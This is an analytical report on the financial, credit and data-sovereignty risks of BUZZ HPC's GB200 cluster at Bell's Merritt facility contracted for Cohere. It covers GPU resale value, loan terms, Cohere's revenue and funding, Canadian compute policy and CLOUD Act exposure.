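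Prices can fall quickly. Amazon cut the on-demand price of its H100 servers by 44% in June 2025, less than two years after it introduced them. The same percentage cut would bring Cohere's price down to about $2.08 an hour. At the start of 2025, Amazon also reduced the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. According to Sterling, HIVE warns that the useful life or resale value of its GPUs could decline faster than it expects.

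By early 2030 the GB200 will also be competing with several newer generations of chips. The power, space and cooling for each GB200 will cost about as much as for a newer chip that does far more work. Companies that train large models want the newest hardware, so they tend to be the first customers to leave old GPUs.

The main argument for a long GPU life is that some customers don't need the newest hardware. BUZZ ordered its A40 GPUs in 2021 and has rented its A-series cards to cloud customers since 2023. It has about 4,200 A-series cards, which would earn $14.7 million in a full year at $0.40 an hour each. Kilic's breakdown of BUZZ's revenue leaves about $15 million for them, so nearly all of them must have been rented nearly all the time. He also said that CoreWeave had rented out some of its 2020 GPUs until 2029.

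This is evidence of demand for old chips, but at $0.40 an hour the GB200s at Merritt would not cover their running costs. An A40 uses about 400 watts, so at that price it earns $1.00 per kilowatt-hour. A GPU in the Cohere cluster uses about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, and would have to rent for $2.17 an hour to earn as much per kilowatt-hour. If the GB200s still earned that rate, BUZZ would be about $17 million ahead after four years.

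Unlike Amazon, Meta lengthened the accounting life of most of its servers, to five and a half years, in January 2025. A large company's accounting choices are only indirect evidence, though. Meta uses its own machines and can move old ones to easier work, while BUZZ has to find someone who will pay for them.

Lenders have more to lose from getting the answer wrong. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) described a $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave took out in August. The loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three. If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal instalments at 9% interest, it would still owe about 45% after three years. The lenders apparently expect the company to rent the GPUs out again.

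But they have other protection. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, noted that CoreWeave itself guaranteed the loan, which covers only 70% of the cost of the GPUs. BUZZ's lender advanced a larger share, about 78%, with a much weaker guarantee, but it wants all its money back within three years. That leaves HIVE's shareholders, rather than the lender, with the risk of what a GB200 will be worth in 2030.

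BUZZ's 9% interest rate does not suggest that the lender was especially worried about the first three years. Cape Fear Advisors listed AI hardware loans at 7% when backed by Meta's contract, 8.28% when backed by SpaceX's credit, and between 12.3% and 16.9% for the energy company Fermi. BUZZ's rate is closer to those on the loans backed by strong companies. The fast repayment probably helped keep the rate low.

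A fourth-year price of $1.32 therefore looks achievable, and about $2.00 is a reasonable central guess based on evidence from 2025 and 2026. This estimate is still very uncertain because no one has yet tried to rent out a large cluster of three-year-old GB200s.

### Contracted and recognised revenue

A company recognises revenue as it provides a service, not when it signs the contract, so BUZZ can record the Cohere fees only after the cluster starts working. An advance payment is a liability at first, because the company owes the customer either the service or a refund. The $35 million deposit on the August contract will therefore add to HIVE's cash well before it adds to its revenue.

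HIVE's quarterly results show the difference. The December and September figures below come from Quartr and Basis Desk. The March figure is calculated from the 52.1% rise to the June quarter reported in The Energy Mag's *HIVE Digital Reports $79.1 Million Q1 Revenue as GPU Cloud Services Scale*.

| Quarter to | Computing revenue recognised | Same rate for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $4.9 million | $19.6 million |
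| March 2026 | $4.7 million | $18.7 million |
| June 2026 | $7.1 million | $28.4 million |
| September 2026 | $8.8 million | $35.2 million |

Halfway through the September quarter, HIVE announced that its active and contracted ARR had reached $180 million. That would be $45 million a quarter, about five times what the business actually earned. Most of the $180 million was to come from the two Merritt clusters, which weren't yet running.

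The September result shows that HIVE's ARR for live GPUs was accurate. Revenue for the whole quarter came to about $96,000 a day, close to the $97,000 the company gave in August for those machines. Only the contracted part of ARR is in doubt. The $97,000 should rise to about $500,000 a day when both clusters are earning their full fees.

Contracted ARR can also mislead investors about what a deal is worth. On the August call, Kilic presented a base case that valued each dollar of annual GPU cloud revenue at $3.50. By that measure, the Cohere contract would add about $262 million to the value of HIVE. But BUZZ will receive only $225 million in total from the contract, or about $174 million after running costs, and it has to spend $165 million on machines to fulfill it. A multiple of annual revenue makes sense only if the revenue continues for many years, and this contract guarantees three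 at most.

HIVE's accounts contain a better measure. American accounting rules, which HIVE now follows, generally require companies to disclose how much revenue they still expect from signed service contracts that last more than a year. This amount, called "remaining performance obligations", excludes periods that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. If HIVE reports close to $225 million for the Cohere contract before service starts, the customer is probably bound for the full three years. A much lower figure would suggest that it can leave early. HIVE might instead account for the deal as a lease of the machines. The accounts should then include a schedule of the lease payments due each year.

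## Checking whether Cohere can use and pay for the capacity

All 2,304 GPUs are for a single customer, so BUZZ's return depends on three years of payments tied to Cohere. HIVE's GPU business also depends heavily on the contract, which accounts for 68% of the $110 million in active and contracted annual revenue that HIVE announced in *HIVE Reports Q1 2027 Revenue of $79.1 Million* (2026). The second Merritt contract later lowered that share to 42%.

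If the payments stopped after one year, BUZZ would still need about $66 million a year to cover the example loan and the running costs assumed earlier. To earn that, it would have to rent out every GPU at $3.28 an hour, only 12% below what it earns from the contract. The table assumes that BUZZ takes three months to find new customers and then rents out the whole cluster.

| New price per GPU-hour | Income over the remaining two years | Shortfall after loan payments and running costs |
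|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $71 million | $62 million |
| $3.00 | $106 million | $26 million |
| $3.72 | $131 million | $1 million |

The $2.00 row is probably more realistic than the $3.72 row. An AI developer is most likely to run out of money when investors and customers are losing interest in AI, and GPU prices would probably be falling then too.

### If Bell owes the money, and if Cohere does

HIVE's wording already suggested that BUZZ's contract is with Bell. The English version of its announcement is more ambiguous than the German one, *HIVE's BUZZ HPC schließt mit Bell AI Fabric einen Vertrag* (2026), whose headline can only mean that BUZZ made the contract with Bell. But a translator may have chosen that reading without knowing the terms, so the German headline adds only a little evidence.

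The identity of the payer matters most when something goes wrong.

| Event | If Bell owes BUZZ | If Cohere owes BUZZ |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere runs out of money | Bell keeps paying and looks for another user | BUZZ loses the fee and looks for another customer |
| Cohere asks for a lower price | Bell decides whether to absorb the difference | BUZZ may have to accept less to avoid an empty cluster |
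| The building loses power for weeks | Bell may withhold the fee, though its own building caused the failure | BUZZ refunds Cohere and tries to recover the money from Bell |

BCE, Bell's parent, takes in more than C$20 billion a year, so the fee would be at most about half a percent of its revenue. The risk of default would be remote, unless Bell only has to pay when Cohere does.

If Cohere owes the money directly, BUZZ's main protection is the cash Cohere holds. An insolvent company in Canada can usually end a contract like this one during a restructuring. The supplier can then claim for its losses, but it ranks behind secured lenders and may recover little.

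Bell also has an interest in Cohere's survival. Its investment arm, Bell Ventures, joined Cohere's latest funding round, and Bell Canada is one of Cohere's customers. So Bell might help Cohere through a difficult period even if it had no duty to pay BUZZ. But if Cohere failed, Bell would lose its investment, a tenant's business and a supplier at once.

### Cohere's business in late 2026

Cohere is best known for its Command family of language models, which Deutscher (2026) describes as open-source in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*. Cohere also lists smaller models for particular jobs. Embed and Rerank, both now in their fifth version, help software find relevant documents. Parse converts documents into a form that AI can process easily, and Transcribe converts speech to text. Cohere's North platform, recently updated to North 2, gives employees AI assistants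 and agents that work with their company's information.

Customers can pay to use Cohere's models over the internet or install them on their own servers. They can also run them in an isolated part of a public cloud or through Model Vault, a service in which Cohere provides dedicated capacity. Private deployments bring in about 85% of revenue, according to *Cohere*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Offering private deployments helps Cohere sell to banks and governments, but many of these customers supply their own GPUs and don't need Merritt.

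Cohere reports annual recurring revenue, which is similar to the run-rate figure HIVE gives for its working machines. Most of the figures below are Sacra's estimates, including those from its *Cohere at $150M ARR*, and the last is a calculation.

| Date | Cohere's annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $62 million |
| May 2025 | $100 million |
| October 2025 | $150 million |
| End of 2025 | $240 million |
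| End of September 2026 | About $400 million |

Cohere said its recurring revenue grew more than 165% in the year to the end of September, but did not give the starting amount (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). Growth of 165% would take Sacra's figure of $150 million to about $400 million. Starting from $130 million or $180 million would give about $345 million or $475 million.

The $240 million is probably Cohere's annualized revenue as of December, although some press accounts, including Deutscher's, call it revenue for all of 2025. If Cohere grew along the path in the table, it took in only about $125 million that year.

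Cohere's revenue growth is better evidence of demand than its customer count, which is harder to interpret. Dina reported that the count had risen twentyfold in a year, to 300, which implies only 15 customers in late 2025. With $150 million of recurring revenue, each would have been paying an average of $10 million a year. Cohere may be counting only customers of certain products, such as North.

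### Funding, merger and listing

Bell's June figure of $1.6 billion for Cohere's total funding is out of date. It included a $500 million round in August 2025, which BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* described as "all-primary", meaning that the money went to Cohere and not to shareholders selling their shares. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reported that Cohere raised another $100 million in September 2025, at a valuation of about $7 billion.

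On 29 October 2026, Cohere (2026) announced the first part of its Series E round, which has a target of C$7 billion, or about $5 billion. Dina gave two valuations, C$35.7 billion and $20.5 billion. They are consistent because the US figure excludes the new money. Adding $5 billion makes $25.5 billion, or about C$35.7 billion.

The companies of Schwarz Group, a large German retailer, are leading the round, and Nvidia is also investing. The Canadian government has agreed to buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares, which would be about 4.5% of Cohere at the full valuation. The government will pay in stages and receive regular reports on Cohere's progress, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere did not disclose how much investors had already committed, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick,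 said the first part included most of the target.

Cohere is also merging with Aleph Alpha, a German developer of AI for businesses and governments. They signed the agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval. By early November, McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, was describing the companies as having merged, but an announcement from either company would be stronger evidence that the deal had closed. The merged business plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

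Cohere has also talked about selling shares to the public, but it had not filed for a US listing by mid-2026, according to Komo, a company directory. A listing would help HIVE's investors as well as Cohere's, because the prospectus would probably disclose large computing commitments.

### Can Cohere afford $75 million a year?

The annual fee of $75 million is about 19% of Cohere's estimated recurring revenue of $400 million. AI developers often spend a much bigger share of their revenue on computing, though 19% would be a lot for most companies. If Bell is reselling the capacity, it may charge Cohere more or less than $75 million.

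In the short term, Cohere's ability to pay depends more on its new funding than on its revenue. If "most" of the target means just over half, the first part of the round is worth at least $2.5 billion. Excluding the entire federal investment of about $1.14 billion, which will arrive in stages, about $1.36 billion remains, six times the value of the whole Merritt contract. Some of that may also arrive later, but Cohere should easily be able to pay in 2027.

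Cohere's ability to pay in the last year of the contract is less certain. The company is not yet profitable and expects to become so only around 2029, according to Komo, so investors' money will probably cover part of the fee for most of the term. In return for the federal investment, Cohere also promised to spend at least C$1.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) on additional computing in Canada by 2030. That is $300 million to $400 million a year over three or four years, at least four times the Merritt fee and possibly as much as Cohere's current recurring revenue.

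The government did not say whether the Merritt contract counts towards that promise. The contract, at about C$315 million, could cover almost a fifth of the promised amount, but the word "additional" suggests spending beyond deals Cohere had already made. If the contract does count, Cohere has an extra reason to keep it going.

Suppose Cohere has $1.36 billion and spends $500 million a year more than it earns. The money would last about two years and eight months, slightly less than the contract's term. Cohere would probably raise more before then, and the later federal payments would help. Still, a company that starts with more than a billion dollars could have trouble paying a $75 million bill by the end of the decade.

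The federal stake may make a rescue of Cohere more likely, but it does not guarantee the company's debts, and political support could weaken. McIntyre reported that Conservative members of Parliament want the government to publish the terms and explain why Cohere needs public money. One of them, Adam Chambers, argued that terms good enough for taxpayers should also have attracted enough private investors. The government has presented the investment partly as a way to secure Canadian AI capabilities, which private investors would not necessarily pay for.

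### What the cluster is for

Bell's June announcement mentioned both serving customers and research, but neither Bell nor HIVE said how Cohere would divide the machines between the two.

Most of the direct statements concern serving customers. Bell Canada wrote of "production-grade AI workloads", which normally means systems in everyday use. Michael Pelosi, Cohere's manager for Canada, said the project gave Cohere "another way to support customers in Canada". A service of this kind is already running. Bell's security business, Bell Cyber, has a specialised model built with Cohere's technology, and Bell runs it on Bell AI Fabric at a site it did not name.

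But Cohere's current hosted business looks too small to justify the cluster. If 85% of revenue comes from private deployments, the other 15% is about $60 million a year worldwide, less than the Merritt fee alone. Sacra estimated in late 2025 that about 55% of Cohere's revenue came from the United States. Even if all the rest came from Canada, hosted services there would bring in only about $27 million. This estimate is rough because it mixes figures from different dates, and because some "private" customers may use capacity that Cohere rents for them, as Model Vault customers do.

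Cohere has reason to use the capacity for research. When it was planning its data centre with CoreWeave, co-founder Nick Frosst said Cohere did not train its language models in Canada because it could not get enough computing there, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. Sacra reports that Cohere also plans to spend part of its new funding on long-term computing for training. The linked GB200 racks suit this work well, and Cohere can start using them for it without waiting for customers.

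Cohere will probably start by using much of the cluster to develop and adapt models, then move machines to serving customers as demand grows. That would fit both of Bell's descriptions. If so, a busy cluster wouldn't prove Canadian demand, since Cohere's own researchers could be using it.

### Cohere's other computing

Cohere has several other places to run its models.

| Arrangement | Location | Main use |
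|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave data centre | Cambridge, Ontario | Training and running models |
| US cloud companies, including Google | United States | Past training |
| STACKIT, Schwarz Group's cloud | Germany | Services for European customers |
| Customers' own servers and clouds | Many countries | Private deployments |

The CoreWeave project is the closest alternative to Merritt. CoreWeave is to build and operate the data centre, with Cohere as its "anchor tenant", a large first customer whose commitment helps justify construction. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Strategic Response Fund* page puts the project at C$725 million, including up to C$240 million in federal money. The government's grant record, *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*, covers training and deployment of language models.

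The C$725 million may be only Cohere's part of the data centre, because the whole project was expected to cost billions. Even so, it is 2.3 times the value of the Merritt contract. We cannot tell how much more computing Cohere will get each year without knowing how many years the money covers.

Schwarz Group could provide even more computing capacity. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reported that the group would supply the merged business with computing through STACKIT and was building a German data centre for 100,000 AI chips. Cohere will presumably get only some of those chips, and serving Canadian customers from Germany would defeat much of the purpose of a Canadian service.

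Merritt probably adds to Cohere's other arrangements in the short term, because Cohere signed up for it after the CoreWeave project and Pelosi presented it as an extra option. Cohere may also use it for some work it would otherwise do in the United States. By 2030, Cohere will probably have bought much more computing capacity in Canada, most of it likely newer than the GB200. It could then let the Merritt contract end even if its business were growing quickly.

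### How much Canadian demand is there?

Canadian organisations have shown interest in Cohere in different ways, but only some of them involve paying for its services.

| Evidence | Type of commitment | What it shows about Merritt |
|---|---|---|
| Bell, RBC and TD Bank | Customers | Real demand, but contract values and the location of the computing are private |
| Bell Cyber's security model | Working service | Demand for Canadian hosting, from a partner in the project |
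| ParlBrief, a federal tool that summarises committee meetings | Small government use | Cohere's Command R+ is one of four services it uses |
| Federal agreement of August 2025 | Agreement to explore uses | No known spending commitment |
| Federal investment of October 2026 | Purchase of shares | Money for Cohere, but no order for its services |

RBC and TD Bank are the best evidence of independent demand, because they are large Canadian companies with sensitive data and enough money to buy from anyone. But banks are among the customers most likely to run models on their own systems.

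Government demand is less firm. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) announced the August agreement, which GuruFocus called non-binding. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* describes ParlBrief, a tool for summarising committee meetings. Such a tool would need only a tiny part of a cluster that can produce millions of words a second.

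Cohere would need about 208,000 users paying an assumed $30 a month to cover the $75 million annual fee, before it paid for anything else. That many users would equal more than half the federal public service. Sacra lists a price of $2.00 per million output tokens, though this may be out of date. At that price, Cohere would have to sell 37.5 trillion tokens a year to cover the fee, or about 150 million 500-word answers a day.

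AI agents could make those totals easier to reach. An agent may read many documents and try several approaches to finish a task, so one employee can use as many tokens as hundreds of people asking short questions. Cohere's main product now provides such agents, and its recurring revenue more than doubled in a year. BetaKit reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney had told ministers to prioritise deploying AI at scale. A few large departments or banks could fill a good part of the cluster if they chose Canadian hosting for daily work.

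Customers may instead choose larger American models because they are more capable. Carney himself said in October that "a very small number of companies" had the most powerful systems. Those companies have also sold more than Cohere. Sacra estimated Anthropic's annualised revenue at $5 billion in July 2025, 33 times its estimate for Cohere three months later. A customer that only needs its data to stay in Canada may be able to use an American model in a Canadian data centre.

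Many organisations will probably use both Cohere's models and American ones. Sacra gives several examples of companies that buy models from more than one developer, and the federal government did so for ParlBrief. Cohere could then get the confidential work while American companies get the hardest tasks. That could be a good business for Cohere, but it would need fewer GPUs than if it replaced American models altogether.

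The machines will probably stay busy, because Cohere can use spare capacity for research. Revenue from Canadian customers is much less certain to cover the fee within three years. BUZZ can tolerate a shortfall as long as Cohere or Bell keeps paying, but it would make renewal less likely.

### Signs to watch

Utilisation, the share of available GPU time that the customer uses, is the earliest sign of whether Cohere needs the capacity. Under take-or-pay terms, which require payment even for unused capacity, BUZZ's revenue could look healthy while Cohere had less and less reason to stay. HIVE may never publish utilisation, but announcements of customers or models running specifically at Merritt would be a partial substitute.

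Late payments should be easier to find. If BUZZ bills monthly and gives the customer 30 days to pay, the contract should raise the total owed to HIVE at quarter-end by about $6 million. A rise of nearly $19 million would mean a whole quarter's fees were unpaid. HIVE might also set money aside for expected losses, which would be a more serious sign than one late invoice.

A delay in the federal payments to Cohere would also matter, since they depend partly on the company's progress. So would a funding round at a lower valuation or a sudden cut in Cohere's research spending.

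Resale is a more ambiguous sign. If Bell or Cohere began offering GB200 capacity at Merritt to other companies, Cohere might have more than it needs, or Bell might have planned from the start to sell some to others. The price would help distinguish the two, because a company with unwanted capacity will often sell it for less than it pays.

The contract should end between late 2029 and early 2030, and renewal talks would probably begin at least six months earlier. BUZZ's two-year Winnipeg contract offers an earlier test of renewal demand, because HIVE should know by mid-2028 whether that customer wants to keep using its ageing GPUs, and at what price.

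## Testing the claim that the computing is sovereign

Cohere's best chance of selling Merritt's capacity to Canadian banks and ministries is the promise that the computing is "sovereign". But the word has several senses, and a service can be sovereign in some but not others.

A buyer may want to know where the data is stored, who operates the machines, who owns the companies, which countries' laws can force them to disclose data, and who controls the supply of chips and software. The table applies each question to Merritt.

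| Question | Position at Merritt | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the data sit? | On machines in British Columbia; the location of backups, logs and support records is not public | Mostly |
| Who operates the machines? | BUZZ, in Bell's building; access by staff outside Canada is not public | Probably |
| Who owns the companies? | Bell is under Canadian control; BUZZ belongs to HIVE, which is run from Texas; Cohere has many foreign shareholders | Partly |
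| Whose law can compel disclosure? | Canadian law, and probably US law too | Not fully |
| Who controls chips and software? | Nvidia, which is subject to US export law | No |

In Bell Canada's announcement, Michel Richer of Bell AI Fabric described the infrastructure as "located, operated and governed in Canada". That description doesn't cover ownership, foreign law or chips, so it is a narrower claim than the word "sovereign" in the headline.

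Canadian officials and lawyers also use different definitions. In September 2025, AI minister Evan Solomon said that sovereign computing meant keeping "key sensitive data" under Canadian law in Canadian-controlled data centres, according to Mondaq's *The privacy advantage of Canadian data centres*. BetaKit's *Canada hopes to build a sovereign cloud to counter US dominance* suggested that this could include health and financial records. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (Fekete and Salloum, 2025) describes data sovereignty as exclusive authority for Canadian courts over data in Canada. This standard is much harder to meet, because a service fails it if any foreign court can also order disclosure.

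### The case for Merritt

The claim is most convincing when Merritt is compared with the usual alternative, in which a Canadian organisation rents AI from a large American cloud company. The customer often depends on that company for the building, the machines, the software and sometimes the model, and could lose all of these at once if the company changed its terms or the US government ordered it to stop. Bell, BUZZ and Cohere divide these jobs at Merritt, so a Canadian buyer could in principle replace one of them and keep the others. Cohere's models would also be on machines in British Columbia, where no foreign developer could withdraw them.

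Solomon argued more broadly in Bell's announcement that the project would help organisations "strengthen control over data and innovation", and that this kind of collaboration keeps jobs and intellectual property in Canada. The Prime Minister of Canada similarly justified October's investment in Cohere by arguing that Canada must be able to build AI as well as adopt it. On this view, sovereignty depends partly on skill, because a country whose engineers have run large clusters and trained models has more options if a foreign supplier cuts it off. Merritt would provide some of that experience, even with American GPUs.

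*From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, objects that security and industrial policy are different problems. Jobs at Merritt may be good for Canada, but a ministry can't judge from them whether a foreign court can obtain its files. This objection is sound, and it applies to much of what the companies and the government have said about the deal. They make a strong case about Canadian capability and bargaining power but a weaker one about who can get the data.

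### Federal policy and federal money

The federal government announced its Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, with C$2 billion over five years. The table combines Lockwood's breakdown with later changes.

| Programme | Budget | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge, for commercial data centres | C$700 million | Up to C$240 million for Cohere's separate project with CoreWeave |
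| AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP), for a public supercomputer | C$705 million at first; C$890 million in the 2026 call to build it | Applications closed on 1 June; no winner appears to be public |
| Upgrades to existing public computing | Up to C$200 million | C$85 million for the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, probably from this part |
| Secure system for government and industry research | About C$95 million, by subtraction | Two federal agencies are to lead it |
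| AI Compute Access Fund, for smaller companies' computing bills | C$300 million at first; now C$1 billion | More than C$118 million committed to 89 companies |

The November 2026 budget proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). That is 100 times the 5 megawatts BUZZ first secured for equipment at Merritt.

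The two largest programmes set different tests of sovereignty. According to Torys' *Canada launches AI SCIP* (2026), SCIP requires that Canadian entities own the core machines or control them by contract, and that Canadian institutions make the decisions. Only non-profit bodies and universities can lead a bid, so Bell or HIVE could take part only as a partner.

The Access Fund has a stricter ownership rule. *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026) explains that a provider counts as sovereign only if it is Canadian-owned and operated, has its decision-making authority in Canada, and processes and stores data there. The fund pays up to 80% of eligible costs from such a provider, but only 50% from a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary. Until November, it could pay 67% for either. Canada's industry department says the definition applies only to this fund,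 though the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants similar criteria for federal contracts.

This could matter for BUZZ's business with smaller customers. On a C$5 million bill, a startup would pay C$1 million if the provider counted as sovereign and C$2.5 million if it did not. Bell probably qualifies, but BUZZ may not, because its parent company is headquartered in Texas. It is also unclear how the fund would treat a startup that bought capacity from Bell on machines BUZZ owns. Who signed with whom could therefore affect the subsidy as well as the credit risk.

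None of these programmes appears to pay for the Cohere cluster at Merritt. Torys' *Digital infrastructure and data sovereignty as national priority projects* (2025) says the government finalised the C$240 million for Cohere's other project in March 2025, more than a year before HIVE announced the Merritt contract. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026) reported that the Access Fund is for companies with fewer than 500 employees and computing costs of C$100,000 to C$5 million. The fee for the Cohere cluster is about C$105 million a year, well above that limit.

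Public money reaches the deal indirectly. Cohere's investors in June already included the Business Development Bank of Canada, which the federal government owns, and PSP Investments, which manages federal employees' pensions. Cohere can also spend some of October's federal investment on cloud fees unless the terms forbid it, so taxpayers may be paying part of the bill for the Merritt cluster without any grant for it. BUZZ's unnamed lender could be a public body, but the loan's 9% interest rate does not look subsidised.

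### Who owns and runs the companies

A company's legal home, head office and shareholders can be in different countries, and each matters for a different reason.

| Company | Legal home | Management and US links |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Canada | Canada | Montreal; its parent, BCE, has shares listed in New York and bought the American internet provider Ziply Fiber in 2025 |
| BUZZ HPC | Not stated in the June announcements | Headquarters in Canada; wholly owned by HIVE |
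| HIVE | British Columbia | Announced a move of its head office from Vancouver to San Antonio, Texas, at the end of 2024; shares listed on Nasdaq |
| Cohere | Canada | Headquarters in Toronto and San Francisco; an office in New York |
| Hypertec | Canada | Montreal; clients in more than 80 countries |
| Nvidia | United States | California |

Bell has the clearest claim to Canadian control, because Canadian law limits foreign ownership of large telephone companies. HIVE is harder to classify. A foreign company with shares listed in the United States has to report as an American one if US residents hold most of its voting shares and its management, assets or administration is mainly American. HIVE uses American accounting rules, which may mean that it meets this test, but some Canadian companies adopt those rules by choice. Its annual filing with the US securities regulator should show whether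 it meets the test.

Cohere promised to keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters in return for the federal investment. That partly answers criticism such as a Western Standard opinion piece questioning what Canada had secured in return for the earlier C$240 million. But the promise doesn't limit who can own Cohere's shares. The company has more than 60 investors, including Schwarz Group and Nvidia (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). Cohere does not appear to publish how much of the company Canadians own or how much voting power each investor has.

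The machines could also change owners if BUZZ defaulted on its loan. If the lender is American, a cluster that looked Canadian when a ministry signed up could have an American owner two years later.

### How the CLOUD Act works

Canadian critics worry most about the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018. Five years earlier, American investigators had served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland, and the company refused to hand them over. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case, as Appleton, in *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, explained. A demand under the Act usually works like this:

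1. Investigators identify a customer or account whose data may be evidence of a crime.
2. They ask a US judge for a warrant if they want the content of messages or files. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence. For basic account records, a subpoena can be enough.
3. They serve the order on a company that offers communication, storage or computing services to the public and falls under US jurisdiction.
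4. The company must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control". It makes no difference whether the server is in Texas or British Columbia.
5. The company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order, for instance because obeying would break another country's law. The judge may weigh the two countries' interests, but the company has no automatic right to refuse.
6. If the court upholds the order, the company must hand over the data or face penalties. The court can also forbid it to tell the customer.

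The Act also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's investigators can send demands directly to the other's providers. Canada and the United States began negotiating one in 2022, but none appears to be in force. Without an agreement, a provider can't use the Act's special procedure for objecting that disclosure would break Canadian law, and has to rely on the court's general discretion.

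American courts could order companies to produce records held abroad long before the CLOUD Act. In 1984 an appeals court upheld a fine of about $1.8 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for its delay in producing records from its Caribbean branches. Investigators had served the demand for those records on the bank's Miami office.

Lawyers disagree about how far this power extends. The US Department of Justice says that constitutional limits strictly constrain it, but the full version of *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* in the Balsillie Papers argues that US jurisdiction is broader than that. Geist (2025), a Canadian law professor, says it depends on whether a company has enough links to the United States for a court there to issue a binding order. He also quotes a concession in a federal white paper that using a Canadian supplier "does not guarantee" protection from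 foreign courts. This directly weakens the simplest argument for Merritt.

### Whose records could a US court reach?

American courts can almost certainly reach HIVE, because they have broad authority over companies with head offices in the United States. It is less clear whether HIVE controls the data that BUZZ holds, because BUZZ is a separate company and American courts do not automatically treat a parent and its subsidiary as one. They ask whether the parent has a legal right to the material or, in some courts, the practical ability to get it. HIVE owns all of BUZZ and can replace its directors, so a separate Canadian subsidiary is fairly weak protection by itself.

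The separation would be stronger if HIVE's staff had no technical access and BUZZ's directors had to refuse orders that broke Canadian law. Microsoft went further in Germany by having an independent German trustee control access to customers' data, but it later dropped the arrangement. Tech Policy Press' *What does a sovereign cloud really mean* concludes that American cloud companies cannot provide sovereignty wherever they put their servers. The argument applies only partly to HIVE because it is legally a Canadian company, but its Texas head office creates much the same exposure.

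BUZZ may not have much to disclose. If Cohere rents bare metal, it can control the operating system and encrypt the disks, which would leave BUZZ with billing records and files it can't read. If BUZZ provides managed services, its administrators could have much wider access.

Cohere's San Francisco headquarters is probably a greater risk to customers' data than HIVE's Texas address. Cohere runs the model, so it is the company most likely to hold questions, documents and answers in readable form. It also has American staff and many American customers, so an American court could find that it has links to the United States despite its Canadian incorporation. D-Central's *The US CLOUD Act and Canadian AI Data* (2026) lists Cohere among the providers the Act covers. D-Central is a vendor, not a legal authority, but its conclusion is plausible.

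The most common answer to this problem is encryption with keys that only the customer holds. If a court ordered Cohere or BUZZ to hand over stored files, they could produce only scrambled data, and the CLOUD Act does not itself require a provider to be able to decrypt it. But the system has to decrypt a document before a language model can do useful work on it, and at that moment someone with enough control of the machine could copy it. Customer-held keys therefore protect archives and backups much better than they protect a live conversation.

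Confidential computing can narrow this gap. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory, isolates it from the machine's operator, and proves which software is running before the customer releases a key. The customer still has to trust the chip maker's design and the software that reads the text. Nvidia has advertised its later Vera Rubin system as its first rack to offer this protection across all the chips, so the older GB200 racks at Merritt may not offer it.

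Keeping less data is simpler. If Cohere deletes each question and answer as soon as it has sent the answer, it will have no past conversations to hand over under a later warrant. But deletion does not protect documents that the customer wants the system to keep, and Cohere may receive an order to preserve data before it deletes it.

Isolated deployment can protect data better. If Cohere's models run on a customer's own servers with no outside connection, Cohere has no practical way to obtain the data, so an American order to Cohere should produce very little. However, the customer has to buy and run the machines and gives up the convenience of a shared service. At Merritt, Bell and BUZZ could reserve a few racks for one ministry and block remote access from abroad, which would prevent accidental mixing with other customers' data. But if Cohere's American staff could still log in to fix faults,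 most of the legal exposure would remain.

Contract terms are the weakest protection against a valid court order. A supplier can promise to notify the customer, challenge foreign demands and disclose as little as the law allows. These promises help because many demands are too broad, and a company that objects may get them narrowed. But a contract cannot cancel a court order, a secrecy order can prevent the promised notice, and compensation cannot make disclosed information secret again.

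Canada could also create a direct legal conflict by using the Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act, which lets the attorney general forbid a company to give a foreign court records held in Canada. Such an order would give Cohere or BUZZ a stronger reason to object, but an American judge could still penalise the company for refusing. Canada is more likely to issue one in a serious dispute with the American government than in an ordinary police case.

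Bell is less exposed than HIVE, because its head office is in Canada and an American subsidiary such as Ziply normally has no right to its parent's files. But Bell does enough business in the United States that American jurisdiction is still a question. Geist describes a Canadian "catch-22" in which small companies may avoid American jurisdiction but lack the money to build a strong alternative, while larger ones tend to have American ties. The Merritt partners fit that description well. Cohere, for example, needs American customers to pay for its research, and serving them makes it more likely to fall under American jurisdiction.

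The CLOUD Act covers particular data in criminal investigations, so it would not let American police browse the data in Merritt at will, although US intelligence agencies have separate powers. American investigators can also use a treaty to ask Canada for evidence, and a Canadian judge then decides. Canadian authorities can demand data held in Canada too, according to a federal document quoted by iNFOnews. Governments could still obtain data under fully sovereign hosting, but a Canadian court would decide.

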